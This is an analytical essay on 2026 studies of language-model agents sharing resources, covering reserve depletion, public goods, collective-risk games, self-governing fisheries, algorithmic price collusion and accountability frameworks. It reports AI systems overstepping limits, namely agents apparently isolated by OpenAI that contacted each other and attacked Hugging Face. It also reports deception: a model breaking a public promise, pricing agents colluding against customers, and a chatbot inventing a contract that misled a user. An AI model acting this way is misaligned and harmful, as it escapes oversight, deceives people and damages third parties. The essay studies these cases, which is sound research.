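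Four copies of one model ran the households for 24 rounds. The researchers told each copy to keep its own supply running throughout the simulation. They also warned it that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but did not ask it to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The copies could not communicate and had no information about what the others had taken or when the simulation would end.

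The results are averages over ten runs of how far the reserve fell below half full, on a scale from 0 (never below half) to 1 (always empty). The last two columns give the researchers' calculation for self-interested users who weight each round at 90% or 95% of the one before.

| Highest daily inflow | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested users, 90% | Self-interested users, 95% |
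|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could meet their needs and overdrew it when it could not. Patient, selfish users would have preserved it in every case. In the scarcest condition, the four households' combined shortfall was only 1.83 kWh a night more than the reserve could replace. Each household could have covered its share by cutting about 0.46 kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible use. Instead, they effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs.

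Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the models to impatient optimisers, though they do not claim to have measured how the models weigh the future. Grok's results better fit a simpler description, in which each household asks every night for all the power it lacks until none is left. By the paper's equations, this habit produces results of about 0.36 and 0.58 in the two scarce conditions, almost exactly matching Grok's. In another condition, with faster renewal and higher demand, the habit gives about 0.71, and Grok's result was 0.717. Impatient users who give each round 90% of the weight of the last would have reached only 0.193. Grok therefore seems to have followed a habit that ignored the future, rather than giving the future too little weight.

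Grok's households cut their electricity use once the reserve was empty. They were short by roughly 110 kWh over the last ten nights but bought only about 28 kWh from the grid in the whole simulation, so they must have gone without around 8 kWh a night. That is over four times the cut that would have saved the reserve if made at the start. This resembles Plumwood's complaint that the egoist notices what he depends on only when it starts to fail, except that these agents had received a warning.

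The calculation considers only users who follow fixed rules, and it finds one approximate equilibrium. There may be another in which patient users drain the reserve because they expect the others to, just as two players may both choose Low because each expects the other to. So self-interest does not require the users to destroy the reserve, though it may not guarantee that the reserve survives. The experiment is evidence against describing these agents as rational maximisers, but not against advising a rational maximiser to use less.

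### Copying the successful

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a different danger, imagining people who each choose an AI assistant and copy the choices of others who do well. Small versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT wrote 9,216 strategies for three games. Half were for users who wanted a "collective" assistant, or one described by a similar word such as "altruistic", and the other half for users who wanted a "selfish" one. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a program. The programs played for 20 rounds and could see how many players had cooperated, but not which ones.

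In the first game, a public goods game, each player has one unit per round and either keeps or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone. If all contribute, each player gets 2 units instead of 1. But a contributor gets back only half of her unit in a group of four, and only about 3% in a group of 64. A selfish player always earns more in a round by keeping her unit, so standard theory predicts that nobody will contribute if everyone knows when the game ends. The second game requires half of the group to contribute to prevent a disaster, and the third involves a stock that grows back if players harvest it with restraint.

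The researchers simulated 512 users. After several games, each user compared her earnings with those of another user chosen at random, and might copy that user's model and attitude. On a scale where the highest possible earnings are 1 and the lowest 0, the probability was

P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(other's earnings − own earnings)))

A user copied someone who had earned 0.2 more than she had with a probability of 55%, and someone who had earned 0.2 less with a probability of 45%. This is a weak preference for success, but the simulation repeated it for 2,000 generations. In the results, welfare is 0% at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest:

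| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the large groups, selfish assistants took over and almost everyone was worse off. Willis and colleagues suggest that collective users survive better in small groups because some groups of four consist entirely of such users, who then do very well. This cannot be the whole explanation, because if some players always contributed to the public good and the rest never did, the non-contributors would still earn half a unit more per round on average in randomly formed groups of four. The surviving collective users probably also benefited from strategies that contribute only while others do, which work better in groups small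 enough for one player's choice to make a visible difference.

Selfish instructions do not always lead to ruin either. In groups of four sharing a stock, welfare was 91% even though 41% of the final users had a selfish Gemini assistant. Gemini's strategies for selfish users were apparently restrained enough to keep a small group's stock healthy.

The public good shows the conflict most clearly. Game theory is less definite about the disaster, because there is a good equilibrium, in which exactly half of the group contributes, as well as a bad one, in which nobody does. In the good equilibrium, any contributor who stops loses a benefit of 2 to save 1. Reaching it is difficult because the players have to settle which half will contribute without talking to each other.

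### Different failures, different diagnoses

The household that drained the reserve could have done better for itself by thinking further ahead, at least if the others had done the same. Thinking further ahead would not raise a user's earnings in a large public goods game, because she loses by contributing however well she understands the problem. She is in a similar position to the five people in the earlier example who share a lake and each take 2 units of fish. Unlike the models in GovSim, those five calculate correctly and overfish only because their interests are separate.

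The energy experiment therefore supports critics who, like Simon, doubt that real agents have the foresight economists assume, but it doesn't support the claim that rational self-interest ruined the reserve. Willis and colleagues' results do support the claim that separate interests can ruin a group, and they also support using standard game theory to predict how groups behave. An engineer might prevent failures of foresight by building agents that plan better. To prevent failures caused by separate interests, she would have to change the rules, the payoffs or what the agents care about, and researchers have begun to test such remedies.

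The second result calls for caution because it depends on the simulation's assumption that people imitate success, as well as on the strategies the models wrote. A formula rather than the models did the copying. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be loyal to a brand, find switching troublesome, or care about things other than payoffs.

### Paying when there is no risk

Both failures involve agents that take too much, but agents can also restrain themselves for no good reason. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a dilemma first used to study climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they may contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool, and they can see everyone's previous contributions. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it does not, they face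 a stated risk of losing everything.

If each player pays an equal share of the target, which is 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays and the risk is p, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. This is 36 when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%, so the group does better to pay only if the risk is above 50%. At zero risk, a player who pays loses the money and gains nothing.

The basic instructions said that the group "must" reach the target but did not state the player's own goal. In another version, the researchers used plainer wording and told each model that only its own final payoff mattered. These are the average amounts paid by each player when all six were copies of the same model:

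| Model | Basic instructions, no risk | Basic instructions, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
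| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the basic instructions, four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive risk, and four of the five paid even when there was no risk. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. In separate questions, three of the models could usually identify the choice with the higher average payoff and changed their answer when the risk changed, but they kept paying the same amount in the game.

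Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. A person who dreads losing everything might pay 20 to avoid a 10% risk. A model told that the group must reach a target may also treat reaching it as its task, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would expect of an assistant that follows norms. The results partly fit this explanation, since most models paid far less at zero risk when instructed to consider only their own payoff. But with the same instructions, Claude Haiku and Gemini still paid about 20 whether the risk was 10% or 90%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

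The models also adjusted poorly to their partners. In 1,000 games, Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five programs that followed simple rules, and the model played optimally in only 186. In all 186, the best play was to pay an equal share, which most of the models did anyway. When the programs always paid 4, they reached the target by themselves after six rounds, so any later payment was wasted. Grok still paid an average of 16.2 units after that point, and Qwen paid 8.1. Addition errors may explain part of this, because the researchers did not display the total.

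Contributing an exact equal share also fails easily if another player contributes less. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in every game, but five copies with one Qwen model reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool just short. Researchers who test only copies of the same model together cannot tell whether an agent adapts to others or follows a fixed rule.

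Huynh and colleagues also simulated competition between the models. In a population of six, all playing in one game, imitation favoured Qwen, because the player who contributes least in a game keeps the most. With 30 agents, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Willis and colleagues found that larger numbers made matters worse, but they enlarged the groups that shared a resource, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept six players in each game and enlarged only the population from which they came. An agent in the larger population also competes with agents in other games, so it can lose to them by ruining its own group.

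Some models paid even at zero risk, when their payments helped nobody. Feminist critics might at first welcome agents that share a burden equally even when a selfish player would pay nothing, but someone who cared about the other players would want to know whether her payment helped them. The models that paid at zero risk were therefore not good examples of either the economists' chooser or a relational one.

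### Tests with stronger models

The three experiments of 2026 used mostly small or inexpensive models, partly because of cost. The agents could not talk, and the main results of the first two experiments came from models set to reason only briefly. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues allowed more reasoning in the scarcest condition, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's and Grok's did not fall. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that each trial with leading models cost 10 to 30 times as much as its other trials. Its nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, therefore played 38 games against fixed strategies and never against each other.

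In the closest test with stronger models, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of money for twelve rounds. Money left in the pool doubled each round, up to a limit. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 kept the pool going in all five of their runs, but the smaller o4-mini did so in only two. The still weaker GPT-4o-mini also succeeded every time, so the results do not prove that stronger models solve the problem. The temptation to take money was also small. An agent earned a third of a unit for each dollar it took and a quarter of a unit for each dollar left in the pool, so its immediate gain from taking a dollar was only a twelfth of a unit.

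Borah then made one agent a "king" that moved last and could take everything the other three had left. With a king, GPT-5 agents never kept the pool going for all twelve rounds, and it lasted fewer than four on average. This is hard to explain as clever selfishness, because if the others leave $75, a king who takes it all earns 25 units instead of 18.75 and then earns nothing for the rest of the game. GPT-4o, an older model, kept the pool going in every run with a king. Relational critics have reason to value this experiment, since most such tests give all agents equal power and so leave out the kind of dependence that Oshana found in the deferential wife's marriage.

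In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied agents that were told to help each other and could do so without losing anything. More capable models sometimes cooperated less, and small rewards for helping improved some models. Lack of skill therefore doesn't fully explain the failures to help, and neither does rational self-interest, because an agent gained nothing by withholding help.

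Letting agents talk may not be enough. According to *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), leading models easily break public promises when it benefits them. In one game with three fishers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take no fish and then took five, after calculating that the lake could sustain that catch. This did no damage, but its partners could not have relied on its word, whereas the students in Ostrom's experiments mostly could rely on each other's. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents not only talk but also govern a version of GovSim themselves.

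In all these experiments, the researchers decided which agents belonged to the group. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had set to work separately on a cybersecurity test, and had assumed were isolated, formed a group themselves. They made contact with each other and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents had coordinated for several days.

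## Designing agents for shared environments, 2020 to 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated well with each other, and their cooperation harmed the company. People who design agents for shared settings therefore need to consider who benefits from cooperation, as well as how to bring it about.

Allan Dafoe and colleagues made cooperation a research programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They observed that AI's most famous successes against opponents came in games like chess and Go, which leave no room for cooperation because one player's gain is the other's loss. They asked researchers to build agents that understand others, communicate, make credible commitments and use institutions. Later proposals differ mainly in whether the designer changes the agent's objective, the norms it follows or the rules it faces.

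### Weights on other agents' payoffs

A designer can write other agents into an agent's utility function. Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2022), in *AI and the Sense of Self*, call this an elastic sense of self. In the simplest case, agent A receives a payoff a, another agent receives b, and A gives the other's payoff a weight γ between 0 and 1:

u(A) = (a + γb) / (1 + γ)

They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. If A thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth (3 + 8γ)/(1 + γ) and defecting is worth (5.5 + 0.5γ)/(1 + γ), so cooperating is better when γ is above ⅓.

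That threshold depends on the other agent being equally likely to cooperate or defect. If A is sure that the other will cooperate, it needs a weight above ⅔ to cooperate too, but if it is sure that the other will defect, a weight above 1/9 is enough for it to cooperate. An agent with a weight of ½ would therefore defect against a partner it was sure would cooperate, and cooperate with one it was sure would defect.

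On the lake with five users, where each unit of fish is worth 12 minus the total catch, concern for others works better, provided everyone has it. If every user gives each of the others a weight of γ, each takes 12/(6 + 4γ). The right-hand columns of the table show what happens if one user is selfish:

| Weight on others | Catch of each, if all five have it | Earnings of each | Catch of each of four, if the fifth is selfish | Earnings of each of the four | Earnings of the selfish user |
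|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ⅓ | 1.64 | 6.25 | 1.2 | 4.32 | 12.96 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 6.75 | 0.86 | 3.67 | 18.37 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

If each of the five agents gives the others' payoffs the same weight as its own, they can earn the maximum by taking 1.2 each. But only the total of 6 is certain, as with Roemer's Kantian users, because such agents are indifferent to who gets the fish. With any weight below 1 on the others' payoffs, equal shares are the only equilibrium.

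Srinivasa and Deshmukh left open whether a few agents without concern for others could "invade" a population that has it. On this lake they could. At a weight of ⅓, a user who stops caring about the others raises his earnings from 6.25 to 12.96, so selfish assistants will spread if people copy whichever assistants earn most. At a weight of 1, the other four stop fishing altogether, and a team that counts the selfish user as a member does the same. But at any weight up to about 0.43, the four still earn at least 4 each, which is what each user would earn if everyone were selfish.

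A designer who cannot observe other users' earnings could penalise a side effect instead. If each agent's utility falls by 4.8 for every unit it takes, each of the five takes 1.2. But she has to know the lake well to choose 4.8, and the penalty restrains only the agents that have it. If four have it, the fifth takes 5.2 and the others take 0.4 each.

Objectives alone therefore cannot protect a shared resource from an agent whose owner chose a different objective. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize instructing or training language models to be more cooperative, because that approach depends on every user and company choosing it, even though each could gain by not doing so.

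### Norms that an agent can break

Agents may also follow norms without weighing anyone's payoff. In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues argued that people often act by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this, and that communities teach the answer through approval and disapproval. A fishing agent built on this idea would take 1.2 because other people who fish there take that amount. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hoped that agents could be guided by the norms of social roles.

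Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, think that the builders of language-model agents have neglected decades of research on such norms. In one older design, programmers represent an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately, so an inspector can check which goal an action serves. Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with such an agent and leaving only some practical details to a language model. In their example, someone wants to avoid a visitor, and their assistant asks the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. The host's assistant should look up the time but should not ask the visitor, because that would reveal who wanted to know. Older communication protocols have different messages for requesting a lookup and requesting that the assistant ask someone, but an agent that communicates in ordinary language may confuse the two.

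Dignum and Dignum reject the easiest way to program a norm, which is as a limit that the agent can never exceed, because a norm's importance becomes apparent when people decide to violate it. People accept, for example, that a man may speed when his partner is about to give birth. Because justified violations are rare and varied, Dignum and Dignum expect language models to learn them badly, especially from data that come mainly from Western societies, though they report no experiment on this.

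An agent that can make exceptions may make too many. On the lake, it might treat its owner's unpaid bills as a reason to exceed the limit of 1.2 every season. People limit such excuses by having someone else judge them. A designer who wants the same check on machines needs an institution to judge their exceptions, as well as a norm.

### Fines and contracts

Institutions can restrain agents that the designer did not build. On the lake, a fine of more than 5.76 would keep a selfish user within a quota of 1.2 if inspectors caught every violation. If they catch only half, the fine must exceed 11.52. The same fine deters her even if she doesn't trust the others to obey, because the more they overfish, the less she gains by breaking the quota. If each of the others takes 2, she gains only 0.64 by breaking it.

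Such a system depends on its inspectors. A user who takes 3.6 earns 12.96, and if a court cannot collect more than that, inspectors must detect more than 44% of violations to deter them. Someone must also pay the inspectors, and violations will be harder to detect if agents are good at hiding their catch.

Tewolde and colleagues compared several institutions in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They gave six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the goal of maximising their own points. In some versions, the same players met repeatedly. In others, players changed partners but could see how a new partner had behaved, sometimes with details of that partner's earlier partners. Players could also let a mediator choose for them according to a publicly known plan, or agree on a contract that required payments to other players for certain actions.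 The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

A contract can change which choice is best for a selfish player. In the researchers' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both agree beforehand that a lone defector will pay the other 2, a player who cooperates gets 2 whatever the other does, and a player who defects gets only 1.

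On the scale below, 0% is what players earn if everybody defects and 100% is what they earn if everybody cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which the models that earned more became more common.

| Institution | Average result | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated meetings | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
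| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selfish assistants did better in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. In this experiment, cooperative agents did better once players met repeatedly or had mediators or contracts, so the institution seems to determine which agents prosper. The last column cannot show what happens in real markets, where enforcing contracts costs money, because the software in the experiment enforced them for free.

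Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these institutions can make cooperation an equilibrium if the repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputations include the records of earlier partners. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so they did not prove that players will reach the cooperative one. This helps explain how reputation could do so badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

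### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* reports an experiment called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents shared a fishery for up to twelve rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish per round. They could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that capped catches, imposed penalties, moved resources between members or expelled a member. Software tested each law on a copy of the fishery, and then the agents voted. A law that won a majority applied in every later round.

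In the abundant version, the fishery could supply 50 units per round and the agents needed 35. A run succeeded if it lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, even if the group had expelled members. Making laws raised the number of successful runs from 21 in 40 to 30 in 40. This gain may be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for making six comparisons. In the harshest version, the supply fell to 28 units, enough for four agents. Only one of the 40 groups with laws succeeded, and none of the 40 without laws did.

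The agents often proposed expelling a member but seldom approved it. Across all versions, about 17% of proposals would have expelled a member named in the preview, and fewer than 2% of these passed. In a separate test with one law, agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

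Groups could also avoid expelling members if they had savings. When the researcher gave them a shared treasury of 100 units in the harshest version of the simulation, eleven of 40 runs succeeded, ten of them with all five members. A well-managed fishery fell short by at most 7 units per round, so the treasury could have covered the shortage for 14 rounds, longer than the simulation lasted, but the other 29 runs still failed. Extended reasoning also led to eleven successes, but all of them involved expelling members.

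These votes support an old objection that group objectives may override the people the group is supposed to serve. Under fatal scarcity, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time. That rose to 91% with a short note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with a note about self-interest. Deleting a simulated fisher may harm nobody, but if each agent represented a household, a sentence in its instructions could lead it to vote away that household's water, much as the deferential wife gives up her own interests.

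A designer could limit what a majority may do to a member instead of relying on the agents' goodwill. In one experiment, approval for expelling another agent fell by 28 points when a note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when the note said that the expelled agent would not survive.

### Cooperation against customers

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside their group. Dafoe and colleagues had warned of this, and Emilio Calvano and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, with no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs charged more than the competitive price and answered any price cut with a temporary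 price war.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on large language models quickly reached high prices, and that seemingly harmless changes to the agents' instructions affected how high those prices were. Ryan Lin and colleagues reported the same year that language-model agents selling several goods could divide the market between them. Both studies used simulations, but Stephanie Assad and colleagues found higher profit margins at real German petrol stations where two local competitors had both apparently adopted pricing software.

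In the earlier example of five firms with the lake's figures, restraint as a group cuts sales from 10 units to 6 and raises the price from 2 to 6. If the firms have no costs, this has two effects:

- The firms' joint earnings rise from 20 to 36.
- The customers' gain, which is the amount by which they value the product above its price, falls from 50 to 18.

The firms gain 16 and the customers lose 32. The firms' payoffs are the same as the fishers', so a designer who considers only the agents' payoffs cannot tell conservation from a cartel. A regulator might require a contract on the lake that she should forbid in the market. She has to ask who else the agreement affects, and they may include people who have no agent to represent them.

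### Who is responsible?

A regulator who finds a cartel can fine its members, but responsibility is harder to assign when harm arises from many agents with different owners. Critics of relational designs may object that if agency belongs to a network, nobody is accountable. Virginia Dignum's earlier answer, that only people can be responsible for what an AI system does, is the right kind of answer but does not identify which people are responsible.

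A framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government deals with this more practically. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide deployments by how much common governance the agents have:

| Setting | Who can control the agents | On the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls them all | One company owns the five boats and sets their catches |
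| Federated governance | Several organisations share agreed rules | Five companies sign up to a quota and pay inspectors |
| Open environments | No central authority | Boats arrive from anywhere, and nobody can fine them all |

In the first setting, the company is clearly responsible. In the second, the agreement can assign duties. The third is the hardest, because the necessary controls may depend on public infrastructure that no single company can provide. Reid and colleagues therefore ask who can act on each risk, and list the risks that nobody can act on. Officials can use this list to decide where a new authority may be needed, but it does not make anyone responsible in the meantime.

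Another approach treats the group itself as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) does this when a model of the group as a single rational agent with a goal correctly predicts its behaviour, including its response to changes. One of the paper's examples is a learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts rewards as accurately as it can and an actor that chooses whatever the critic rates most highly. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they act as if they did, and an engineer who examined each part separately could miss this.

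The researchers also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with predicting no change, this reduced the error by 95.0% under a voting rule designed to encourage honest votes and by 88.6% when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error grew by 9.3%. The usefulness of treating a country as one agent may therefore depend on its voting rule.

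However, a model that predicts a group's behaviour is a poor basis for blaming the group. The five selfish users of the lake take 10 in total, as would a single agent that maximised 12X − 0.6X², where X is the total catch. If the 12 rose to 15, both would take 12.5. For changes of this kind, the five behave exactly like one agent with a goal that none of them has, but it would be odd to say that they had conspired to overfish.

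A regulator could still hold the group liable without deciding whether it is an agent. If she can measure only the total catch, and checks it half the time, she could fine all five users slightly more than 11.52 each whenever she finds the total above 6. No user then gains by cheating if the others comply. But if one user does cheat, the four innocent users are fined too, and once he has pushed the total over the limit, they have less reason to hold back because they face the fine anyway. To avoid both problems, she needs to know which boat took the fish.

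### The user's own choices

Even an agent that has a known owner and does exactly what that owner wants may serve other people badly. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Full-Stack Alignment* with a user who goes online to find meaningful connection. The recommendation system measures her engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each part of the system may meet its own target even though her original aim has been lost.

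Edelman and colleagues argue that a ranking of a person's preferences is an unreliable guide to her values, because her behaviour may also reflect social pressure or addiction. Written principles can be too vague to apply. An instruction to be helpful, for example, may not settle whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models, which specify what form a value must take without prescribing which values people should have.

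One such method comes from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviewers asked what people would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive. Asking them to rank recommendations would have divided them, and asking for principles might have produced slogans such as "pro-life". People who disagree about abortion may agree on what to pay attention to, though they could still disagree about which reply is kind.

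This approach has the same difficulty as purified preferences. If a woman says she relaxes by scrolling through videos, and a system classifies it as a compulsion, somebody has overruled her. Edelman and colleagues want to constrain only the form of values, but excluding addictions and passing fads already requires a judgment about what matters to her. They acknowledge the approach is still mostly theoretical.

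Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, worries about choices that people make before they know what they value. Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, often irreversible decisions that people consciously face. People may instead drift into a new life through small steps, and Ji argues that AI can make this look like opting because they see plenty of options while losing the ability to question them.

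Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, then promised him a contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but it never took place. He later took more than 500 printed pages of the conversation to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

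Ji asks designers to admit what a system cannot predict, to fit advice to people's circumstances, and to help people recover the alternatives they lost by following bad advice. The second requirement extends Gigerenzer's ecological rationality from decision rules to the social conditions in which people use them. A student with well-informed parents can treat a chatbot's career advice as one opinion among several, but a student with nobody else to ask may rely on it completely. This emphasis on social conditions is close to a causal view of relational autonomy, in which other people help a person become able to choose.

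Ji offers no test for distinguishing this illusion from ordinary influence, and parents and teachers also make some futures look more attractive than others. The guard's case hardly needs a new concept, because the contract did not exist and an honest system would not have offered it. Ji's other example better justifies one. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, and AI then automates much of the entry-level work, though nobody has lied to the student. An assistant could not have predicted the job market reliably, but it could have said so and suggested talking to people who had recently looked for such jobs.
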